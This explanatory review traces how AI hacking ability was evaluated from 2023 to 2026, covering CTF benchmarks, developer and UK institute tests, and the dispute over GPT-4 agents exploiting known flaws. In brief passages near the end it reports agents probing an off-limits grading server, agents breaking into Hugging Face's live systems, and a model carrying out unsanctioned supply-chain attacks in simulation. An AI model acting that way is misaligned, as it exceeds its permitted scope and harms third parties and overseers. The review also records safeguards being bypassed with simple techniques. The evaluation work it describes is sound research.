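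The balance seems to shift towards newer models on harder tasks. Deng and colleagues found the same shift in 2026 when they compared five older penetration-testing systems.

### Signs of remembered answers

The Palisade team was also suspicious of its own high scores. When stuck, an agent built on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted the flag from a different challenge. In one case, an agent working on task 16 visited a web address from task 54, although nothing it had been given mentioned that address.

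To check whether the training data included the benchmark, the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, and it got nine right. Seven of the nine took only one or two turns, which the researchers saw as a sign that these were simple. They could not be certain, but thought it likely that the training data included some of the benchmark.

Memory alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-4o had the same training in both set-ups but solved 26 challenges in one and 79 in the other, though longer runs with more attempts may have given it more chances to recall something. Contamination is a more serious problem when comparing different companies' models, because one may have been trained on more of the write-ups than another. The CSAW challenges were only months old when the New York group tested GPT-4, so that result is somewhat more trustworthy.

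Once models had solved nearly all of its tasks, researchers could no longer use InterCode-CTF to distinguish between the strongest models, so they moved to larger or harder sets. These included one from the New York group, which Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) presented in *NYU CTF Bench*. InterCode-CTF is still useful for testing less capable models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) applies it to models small enough to run on a user's own computer.

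### AI in the contests of 2026

By 2026, AI agents were changing capture-the-flag contests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025–26 season as seen by players and organisers at the University of Warwick. At Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one required players to deceive the organisers in person, one ran on a physical games console, and one was a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically.

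The qualifying round of DiceCTF, one of the more difficult contests, is a better test of technical skill. Language models solved every binary exploitation problem in it except one involving the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-4 had solved none of the four school-level binary exploitation challenges in InterCode-CTF. Models had improved even more in cryptography, where they could now reliably solve easy and medium challenges but still failed on problems that required new mathematics.

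The Warwick group also built its own agent after the organisers of a beginners' contest told the group that language models were not much help. The agent solved 20 challenges in under ten minutes.

These observations come from selected events and are supported by three interviews, and the contests did not record how much each team contributed. They are strong evidence that agents could solve difficult challenges, but weaker evidence of how often they did so without guidance. Macaulay and colleagues credit the change mainly to agents that can use debuggers and browsers, and to context windows that had grown from about 8,000 tokens to nearly a million.

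Human rankings have become less useful as a baseline now that teams can use AI agents to solve challenges. The New York group could compare GPT-4 with 1,176 teams in 2023 because few of those teams are likely to have used agents. A high rank in 2026 may reflect a team's spending on the best models. At one European event in October 2025, a team reportedly spent about $8,000 on models.

Two anecdotes suggest that the effects on beginners were mixed. One newer player was stuck on a challenge that accepted only printable characters as input until an assistant named the type of problem and suggested an approach. The same study describes a contest for younger players whose organisers supplied a deliberately limited model. Many teams tried to get the answers from it, failed, and lost interest in the challenges.

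### How far a flag resembles a break-in

Some of the solved challenges are directly relevant to real attacks, because their creators rebuilt a flaw they had found in a real product so that others could learn from it. The method a model uses to exploit the rebuilt version would probably work on similar software.

But many challenges have little to do with breaking into computer systems. Only 6 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF were in web or binary exploitation, the two categories closest to an actual attack. Palisade excluded some tasks, leaving 85, of which 3 were in those categories. The agent solved all three, but its 95% score mostly reflects decoding, searching files and reading programs.

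Contest players also get information that an attacker lacks. The New York prompts included each challenge's category and point value, the relevant files and the flag's format. GPT-4 solved one InterCode-CTF task by searching a file for "picoCTF", which begins every flag in that set, but valuable data on a company's network has no such label to search for.

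## Tests by AI developers and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024

In 2024, AI developers and the British government relied on capture-the-flag challenges, an imperfect substitute for real break-ins, to judge whether new models were dangerous. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, and the UK AI Safety Institute tested five publicly available ones. All four found that the models failed most tasks that required expert skill or long plans. Anthropic and OpenAI also converted their results into risk levels, which required them to decide what level of hacking ability was unacceptable.

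### Google's tests of Gemini

Google published its first results in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models. Its testers gave the models capture-the-flag challenges and a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Ultra, the largest model, solved various entry-level challenges, but every model struggled with challenges that involved "longer-range exploration and planning".

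Google also tested whether the models understood security flaws in source code. In one test, they had to recognise changes to a program that fixed a security problem. This skill would help an attacker, because a fix shows where copies of the program that have not been updated are weak. In a second test, the models had to spot vulnerabilities in individual functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program. Google called the accuracy on both tests "notably low".

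In March 2024 Google DeepMind gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested Gemini on InterCode-CTF, the set of school-level challenges that GPT-4 had attempted in 2023. Gemini solved 24 of 81 challenges, according to Turtayev and colleagues, a smaller share than GPT-4 had solved in the original study. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), an independent paper, described Gemini's performance as poor and only marginally better than that of Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from the software company Salesforce. Comparison with a freely available model is the kind of baseline Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. If this one is representative, Gemini gave attackers little that they could not already download for free.

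These tests soon became less informative. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes three levels of challenge: easy ones from InterCode-CTF, medium ones written by Google, and hard ones using machines from Hack The Box. By mid-2025 the easy and medium sets were too easy for Google's models and the hard set was still too difficult, so none showed much difference between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0. A finer test of separate skills showed significant gains at every level. Google still concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical level for cyberattacks, because the model could not consistently complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges.

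### Claude 3 and the expert threshold

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 with a model card, a document describing their abilities and risks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the tests had to show whether the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, belonged at ASL-2 or at the more dangerous ASL-3. Anthropic set two conditions for ASL-3 in cybersecurity:

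- Opus had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert task. The tasks involved finding an advanced vulnerability in a body of code or writing a working exploit for one.
- Anthropic's security experts then had to read the successful attempts and judge that they showed a security researcher's intuition about vulnerabilities.

Opus did not pass. It scored 30% on one of the vulnerability-discovery tasks, which is above 20%, but passing required more than one class of task. The experts also gave that score less weight because Opus had needed substantial hints and the task started with the attacker already at the difficult last step.

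Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress in any of the tests. It tended to try one generic exploit after another and often misunderstood code that would also mislead an inexperienced researcher. But when given detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work.

These results are reassuring about beginners but less so about experts, because only an expert could have supplied the hints and made the corrections. Anthropic did not measure how much time Opus would have saved an expert.

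Anthropic ran a trial in which one group answered questions about harmful biology with Claude 3 and another answered them with Google alone. It found what it believed was a minor gain in accuracy from the model without safeguards, along with a saving in time. Anthropic called such trials "highly informative measures of marginal risk" for biology, but reported none for cybersecurity.

Some of Anthropic's tests of autonomy also involved hacking. One task was to steal users' keys from a practice service through a database flaw, and another was to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Anthropic's warning sign was success on at least half of five such tasks, with a pass rate of at least 10% on each. Opus failed at least three of the five, but it passed an easier version of a task to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that would steal users' keys.

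To find out how much Opus could do, Anthropic tested a version that refused fewer requests, and it improved the prompts and tools over several rounds. It still thought that better prompting and extra training might fix some of the failures, and wrote that the results did not comprehensively rule out risk.

By 2025, Anthropic's models had become much better at hacking on their own. The Stack reported that Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 tasks from Cybench, a set drawn from four competitions. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

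### OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its risk assessment in August. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model Low for cybersecurity. The overall rating was Medium only because OpenAI uses the highest of four category ratings and GPT-4o was borderline Medium for persuasion.

The cybersecurity test had 172 capture-the-flag tasks in web exploitation, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. GPT-4o worked in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, which it could use up to 30 times in each attempt. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, 0% at university level and 1% at professional level.

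OpenAI did not say how many of the 172 tasks were at each level, but 1% of the professional tasks can only be one or two tasks, so the higher score at professional level than at university level means very little. GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but it often did not switch to another strategy when the first one failed. In other attempts it missed a key insight or filled its context window by printing large files.

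GPT-4o's score on the high-school tasks looks low compared with the score Turtayev and colleagues got from it on InterCode-CTF. Part of the gap must come from the tasks, since OpenAI's four categories left out the file-searching and forensics challenges that models found easier. But better prompts and tools greatly raised GPT-4o's score in Turtayev's study, so OpenAI could also have missed much of the model's ability. OpenAI said it had tried various ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities, including custom training "where relevant", but did not say which it had used for cybersecurity.

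OpenAI asked METR for an outside assessment. METR ran a simple agent on 86 longer tasks, some of them in cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in autonomous capabilities over GPT-4.

### From a solve rate to a verdict of low risk

The meaning of Low comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy published the December before. It defines four levels of cybersecurity risk.

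| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Gives meaningful help only with non-programming work, such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed at turning a known exploit into an attack |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against well-protected targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation when given a detailed strategy |
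| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in all software projects without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk level after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was High or below. The relevant threshold for GPT-4o's cyber rating was the one between Low and Medium.

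OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and defined them in words rather than by solve rates, so someone had to decide what 19%, 0% and 1% implied. The reasoning must have been roughly that professional capture-the-flag tasks are simpler than real attacks, so a model that solves almost none of them alone probably can't take over much of a professional attacker's work, and therefore probably can't double that attacker's speed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended the rating.

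The last step is the weakest, because Medium is a threshold for uplift and the test measured what GPT-4o could do alone. Suppose a professional needs ten hours to adapt a known exploit, six of them for routine programming. A model that cut the routine part to half an hour would reduce the total to four and a half hours, making the professional more than twice as fast. Working alone, the same model might score zero on the task if it could not do the other four hours of work.

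OpenAI had thought of testing this directly. The framework includes a sample scorecard showing what evidence for a Low rating might look like, with "X%" in place of real thresholds. In one test, security professionals look for flaws in web servers with and without GPT's help. Another measures how much higher players in a hacking contest score when they use ChatGPT connected to a vulnerable machine. The GPT-4o card reports neither test.

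OpenAI's definitions of Low and Medium also left a gap between them. A model that made attackers' programming 50% faster would help with more than the translation and data analysis described under Low, but it would fall short of the doubling that OpenAI gave as an example for Medium. OpenAI said it rated GPT-4o Low because the model did not meet the Medium threshold. In practice, then, Low covered everything below Medium, including some models that were useful to attackers.

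GPT-4o's cyber rating gave little weight to two kinds of help, social engineering and the discovery of vulnerabilities. OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of the Low definition, reasoning that the harm comes from building and using an exploit. It put social engineering under persuasion, so the cyber rating did not reflect phishing, where the GPT-4 testers had seen the clearest help. The persuasion rating did not cover phishing either, because OpenAI based it on experiments about political opinions.

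The limit of ten attempts also makes the result harder to interpret, because an attacker who can make hundreds might succeed at a task that GPT-4o failed in the test. But the limit is unlikely to explain a score of almost zero across so many tasks.

Critics at the time focused on the policy's wording. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy but found it "very vague" in places, thought the Critical thresholds too high, and noted that it depended on OpenAI following its spirit. That last point applies to GPT-4o's Low rating, which was probably right for attacks by the model alone. OpenAI reached the rating by judgement, and an outsider could not have derived it from the published rules.

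### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it was now planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability.

GPT-5 had some impressive results despite its lower score. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) describes how the model solved ten challenges across three contests. One was a cryptography problem that took GPT-5 about 35 minutes and that only 32 of 368 human teams solved. Another took it about 20 minutes, and only 36 teams solved it. A model's average score can therefore be a poor guide to the hardest task it can do, and that task matters more to an attacker who needs only one way in.

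OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, about 18 months after publishing its Low rating for GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model, citing test results and expert assessments. It had rated all its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or below. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

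OpenAI had also changed its standard of proof. It rated GPT-4o Low because the model had not shown enough ability to reach Medium. By the summer of 2026, it was acting on the possibility that a model had reached a level. This more cautious approach may explain some of the climb from Low to Critical, but the rise in scores shows that most of the climb came from real gains in ability.

### The UK institute's first published tests

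Britain's government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test advanced models. AISI published its first detailed results in May 2024, just before an international AI safety summit in Seoul. Its *Fourth progress report* dates the testing to April. The institute tested five models from major laboratories and referred to them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

AISI gave each model three sets of capture-the-flag challenges: 83 from picoCTF for high-school students, 12 from New York University's CSAW contest for university students, and 10 that its own experts had written and kept private. The models could run Python code, type commands and edit files, and for the harder challenges they had the specialist tools that Shao and colleagues had used. AISI counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

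The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes succeeded at reverse engineering but made no progress in any other category. GPT-4 had done better in the New York study, solving 12 of 26 CSAW challenges, including some in web security and binary exploitation. This may be partly because the New York researchers allowed ten attempts.

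The private challenges were a check for contamination, since no model could have seen their solutions. The models did about as well on them as on the public ones, so AISI thought it unlikely that leaked solutions explained the results. However, ten challenges are too few for a strong check. If a model solved five of them, its true success rate on similar challenges could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

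AISI also tested the models on general software tasks. Two completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, but no model completed a long task. The models often made good initial plans but then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes, much like the agents in the capture-the-flag studies. In a separate test of safeguards, simple techniques got every model tested to answer almost all of the harmful questions at least once in five attempts. The models' lack of ability therefore gave more protection against misuse in 2024 than their refusals did.

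Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute did not assign risk levels, and it said that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". This caution was sensible, given how narrow the tests were. But because the institute withheld the models' names, outsiders could not compare its findings with the developers' own claims.

### Time horizons

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, went on to build harder tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, meant for someone with less than a year's experience. By 2025 they completed 50% on average, and one model had become the first to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

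Better elicitation again improved results. The institute spent two weeks working on a leading model's prompts and tools, which raised the model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold could also match an ordinary one's results with only about 13% of the tokens. A developer that tests with an ordinary scaffold may therefore underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how many tokens it needs.

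To compare models over several years, AISI adopted a measure called the time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, runs the models on all the tasks, and works out the length of task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

New horizon = old horizon × 2^(m/d)

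In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, d, at eight months, which would turn 16 minutes into about 45 minutes after a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would give about 94 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

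The exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, which understated what the newest models could do. These problems affect the size of the increase more than its direction. The estimate from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

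### The 32-step simulated attack

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real intrusion. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on them, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

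GPT-4o's result is useful evidence about OpenAI's 2024 rating. The model barely got started on a test much more realistic than a set of separate challenges, so OpenAI was right that it could not carry out an attack alone. The test did not measure how much the model could help a person.

Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results by up to 59%, and required no extra technical skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated a human expert would need for all of them.

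Within months, models were completing the whole attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on the simulated attacks and said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model, after Mythos Preview, to finish the company attack. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. GPT-5.5 had completed the company attack in three of ten.

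Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because they were small, had no active defences, and gave the model network access from the start. The institute said that its results could not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems, and it was adding active defences to new tests. Other testers were also having to replace their exercises. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that fixed challenges no longer captured how the best models behaved in realistic environments.

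Some of the newest tests measure whether a model stays within its instructions. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The hacking tests in the 2024 assessments did not cover this kind of harm, because they were built on the assumption that a person would choose the targets.

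## The dispute over GPT-4 agents that exploit known vulnerabilities

In three papers between February and June 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and their colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that agents built on GPT-4 could attack websites and exploit real software flaws without human help. Their results contrasted with those of AI developers and the British government, who were finding that models failed most expert tasks. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had once tested web applications professionally, argued in response to the first two papers that the agents were doing what free tools and published exploits could already do.

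### Test websites and real ones

In February 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested ten models on 15 vulnerabilities in isolated test websites (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*). Each model had a browser, a command line, six public documents about web hacking, and detailed instructions to pursue promising ideas and change strategy after a failure. The researchers did not tell the models which vulnerability a site contained. They gave each model five attempts per vulnerability, of ten minutes each.

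GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws at least once and succeeded in 32 of its 75 attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and the eight open models exploited none. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4's score fell to about 2 of 15, so an assessor using a simpler scaffold could have reached the opposite conclusion.

The group then ran the agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. Fang and colleagues acknowledged finding no concrete harm there, but ended the paper by calling their results "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models".

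"LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites" estimated that a successful attack by a GPT-4 agent cost $9.81, because each attempt cost about $4.19 and 42.7% of attempts worked. It put the cost of a human analyst at about $80. But the 42.7% success rate comes from test websites. At $4.19 an attempt, one attempt on each of the 50 real websites would cost about $210 in total and produce one flaw of little use to a thief.

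Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, objected that the group had not compared the agent with existing tools. One such tool, sqlmap, is a free program that finds and exploits flaws in how websites query their databases. It had automated some of the same attacks for years. Rohlf thought the agent needed about as many actions as such tools, or possibly slightly fewer. He also noticed that the agent had read a test site's source code, which attackers often can't do when a business has written its own code. His criticism was fair, since the paper could not show uplift without comparing the agent with existing tools.

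### Thirteen of fifteen published flaws

For the April paper, the group moved from test websites to real software and collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities. Most were in web applications, one was in a Python package, and another was in software for managing containers (isolated bundles of a program and everything it needs). All but one had an entry in the public CVE catalogue. The group reproduced the flaws on its own machines and gave the agent the public description of each.

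According to IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*, the agent had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and access to web search results. It needed only 91 lines of code and a 1,056-token prompt.

| System | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent with the public description | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| GPT-4 agent without the description | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| GPT-3.5 and the open models | 0 of 15 |
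| ZAP and Metasploit | 0 of 15 |

ZAP is a free scanner for flaws in websites. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the vulnerabilities when allowed five attempts at each, but only 40% of single attempts worked. The group estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit.

Fifteen flaws are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 62% and 96%. The sample was not random, because the group kept only open-source flaws that it could reproduce. Rohlf suspected that this selection was the main reason the result was misleading. His suspicion was reasonable, since a flaw that researchers can easily reproduce is probably also easier to exploit.

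The fall from 13 to 1 is as important as the 87%. Fang, Kang and colleagues concluded from it that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting one, which agrees with OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and new vulnerabilities a year earlier. They disagreed with the other assessors about exploitation. OpenAI's testers had found GPT-4 poor at building exploits, but this agent seemed to build them for most of the flaws it attempted.

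GPT-4 could not have remembered all the answers from its training, because 11 of the 15 flaws became public after its training data ended. The agent failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least nine of those 11. But it could search the web, so it could have found answers there.

### Exploits already on the web

Rohlf based his second reply, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), on the agent's access to web search. He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, though not necessarily the 11 that were too recent for GPT-4's training data. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to each one in its entry for the flaw. He thought the agent had probably found these exploits and run or adapted them, which would make it an "intelligent scanner and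 crawler" but not a system that could write exploits by itself.

He also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without any search results. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. This supports his explanation for that flaw, but he ran only one trial and did not have the group's prompt and tools, so he did not replicate their experiment.

Rohlf's explanation probably doesn't cover every success. He found no public exploit for four of the flaws, and the agent failed on only two flaws overall, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. He may have missed some public exploits, but one of the attacks, on online shops, also required the agent to use several tools and write code for the particular site, which is more than running a script from a web page.

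Other security specialists doubted that the agent was "autonomous". Gregory (2024), writing for IBM, quoted Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who wondered whether it had worked without human intervention. Yang saw language models as "a co-pilot for hacking" that still needed human instructions and feedback.

### The withheld prompts

Anyone with the logs could have checked Rohlf's explanation by looking at which pages the agent had opened, but the group did not publish the logs, prompts or code. In February it had argued that security researchers commonly describe an attack in general terms and withhold the detailed instructions to give others time to prepare defences. It judged that the risks of a full release outweighed the benefits. In April it added that it had told OpenAI about the findings before publication, and that OpenAI had asked it not to release the prompts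 to the public. The group offered the prompts to people who asked.

Rohlf replied that these were simple, known attacks, that defenders needed the information, and that everyone should assume criminals already had similar tools. OpenAI's request is a good reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker reason to withhold a list of the web pages the agent had visited, since any exploits on those pages were already public.

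The group had itself faced the same obstacle. In the April paper, it noted that Google DeepMind's agent seemed to perform substantially worse than its own on capture-the-flag challenges, and guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference. It couldn't be sure because Google had not released the details of its agent.

Fang, Kang and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct answer to Rohlf, but their third paper dealt with his main objection.

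### A team of agents without descriptions

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, withheld the descriptions of the flaws and made sure that the agents did not look them up with a search engine. They also chose only flaws published after the training cutoff of their model, GPT-4 Turbo. The agents therefore could not have copied an exploit written for the flaw they were attacking.

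A single agent tended to keep trying one kind of attack and had trouble going back to try another, so the group divided the work. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager chose among six other agents, most of them specialists in one kind of attack, and passed on information from earlier attempts. Each specialist had five or six documents about its kind of attack.

The team of agents exploited 8 of the 15 flaws the paper counts (53%) within five attempts, though the paper's table lists only 14 flaws and a later version gives 14 as the total. One third of the team's single attempts succeeded. The paper's ratios imply that a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws exploited about 3 of the 15, and that the April agent, which had descriptions, exploited about 11. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none.

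This is the strongest of the three results, because it shows GPT-4 attacking flaws without instructions specific to them. But "zero-day" in the title is misleading, because the flaws were already public and only the agents lacked the information. Schneier (2024) likewise wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". The agents still had to locate each flaw themselves, and in one run an agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the catalogue.

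The comparison with existing tools was still weak. Metasploit mainly runs ready-made exploits for known flaws, so its score of zero on recent flaws in little-known software is not surprising. The group left out sqlmap, the tool Rohlf had named in February, because it could not finish within OpenAI's ten-minute limit, which would not have applied to a person running sqlmap by hand.

### The value of a published exploit to a beginner

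Rohlf showed that the April result did not require GPT-4 to invent exploits, but he did not show that it gave attackers no uplift. He tells his colleagues not to confuse "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI", but what an attacker can only do with AI depends on the attacker's skill. An expert can run a published exploit without a model, while a beginner may be unable to choose the right one, adapt it to the target or understand why it failed. If an agent does all of that, the beginner can carry out an attack they could not have carried out before, even if the whole exploit came from the web.

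The April paper doesn't measure this gain either, because the group tested no beginners, with or without the agent. Its result makes uplift for beginners plausible, and is stronger evidence for it than the capture-the-flag scores from the same months, because the flaws were in real software. It is weaker evidence about whole attacks, in which exploiting a website is only one stage.

Experts would have gained less. In February the group had valued an analyst's time at $50 an hour, and at that rate $8.80 buys about ten and a half minutes. An expert who already has a working exploit may need no longer than that. Agents do have the advantage that an attacker can run many at once.

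Rohlf also went beyond his evidence. His essay criticised others for a lack of evidence, yet it claimed that models gave defenders "orders of magnitude" more uplift than attackers and offered no measurement of either.

### Tests that others could repeat

The Illinois researchers later released the kind of test that Rohlf had wanted. In March 2025, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, including Fang and Kang, published *CVE-Bench*, with code and data for 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. They built a working exploit for each vulnerability to prove that a solution existed, which took 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability, including set-up. A program checked whether an agent had achieved any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as an administrator.

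They tested three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the scores were far lower than in 2024. The paper contains two sets of figures, with a best rate of 13% in the abstract but 13% without descriptions and 25% with them in the results section. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which compares results on the benchmark over time, uses the lower set, which is four of the 40 flaws (10%) without descriptions and five (12.5%) with them, within five attempts.

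The team design from June was one of the three agents, so by the lower figures it exploited at most 10% of the vulnerabilities without descriptions, compared with 53% in its original test. The two tests used different vulnerabilities and models, so the results are not directly comparable. But the drop suggests that the small sets of vulnerabilities used in 2024 were unusually favourable to the agents.

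The team's successes also fit Rohlf's description of a model that joins existing tools. This time it had sqlmap, and attacks that read a site's database made up 68% of its successes without descriptions. In one case, sqlmap found the weak point, but the supervising agent told its specialist to continue without the tool, which an experienced tester would be very unlikely to do. Twelve handwritten attempts failed before the specialist went back to sqlmap and got the data.

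Publishing the benchmark also let others find its mistakes. According to estimates from a July 2025 audit, reported in *CyberEvolver*, a correction to the benchmark lowered the best result for one kind of database attack from about 57.5% to 12.5%, removing about 18 apparent successes out of 40. Nobody outside the Illinois group could look for similar errors in the April 2024 paper.

By 2026, researchers were testing much harder kinds of exploitation. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. In each task, an agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. The model developers' safeguards were off in the main tests. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation was still challenging, but the best models succeeded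 on a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks.

Anthropic removed the description and gave its models security patches instead. Given 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits without human help. This task was much harder than the one given to GPT-4 in April 2024, and the result is far less open to the objection that the model was running somebody else's script. Anthropic was testing its own model, and it noted that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But it regarded exploit writing as the step that had most often held attackers back. It cited a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which found that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit.

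Rohlf wrote in April 2024 that there was little evidence of models exploiting complex flaws, which was reasonable at the time. Results from 2026 provide such evidence, but they don't show that GPT-4 had the same ability.

The newer agents also strayed beyond the systems they were meant to attack, a problem that neither side had discussed. Zhu and colleagues had seen agents waste turns studying the server that graded them, although the rules put it off limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

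## Government forecasts of the AI cyber threat

The AI developers and the researchers at Illinois tested what models could do. Government agencies had to forecast what attackers would do with them, which also depends on who has the money, skill and motive. The most detailed public forecast of the period is *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It covers the following two years and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic work.

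Government forecasters expected AI to make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging, mainly by helping attackers write better phishing messages, research targets and sort stolen data. They expected much less change in the stages that demand the most skill, such as writing exploits and moving through a network.

### Seven phrases for probability

British intelligence analysts express probabilities in fixed phrases. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists them with approximate values.

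| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probabilities in words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. "Realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds, though it can sound like a much smaller chance. "Unlikely" is also easy to misread, because an event described that way should still happen about three times in ten. One such event is therefore not enough to show that a forecast was bad.

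The same guidance describes a separate rating of high, moderate or low for the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. The NCSC gave no such ratings in January 2024, so readers can't tell which of its judgements rested on good intelligence and which rested mostly on argument.

### The judgements of January 2024

Sorted by probability, the main judgements were:

- **Almost certain:** AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It would make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective and harder to detect, and help attackers analyse stolen data. Towards 2025 and beyond, criminals and states would be able to buy better AI-enabled tools.
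- **Highly likely:** only attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and ample resources would manage the more sophisticated uses.
- **Likely:** novices would use AI to get into more systems, which would add to the global ransomware threat.
- **Unlikely:** anyone would achieve the more advanced uses before 2025.

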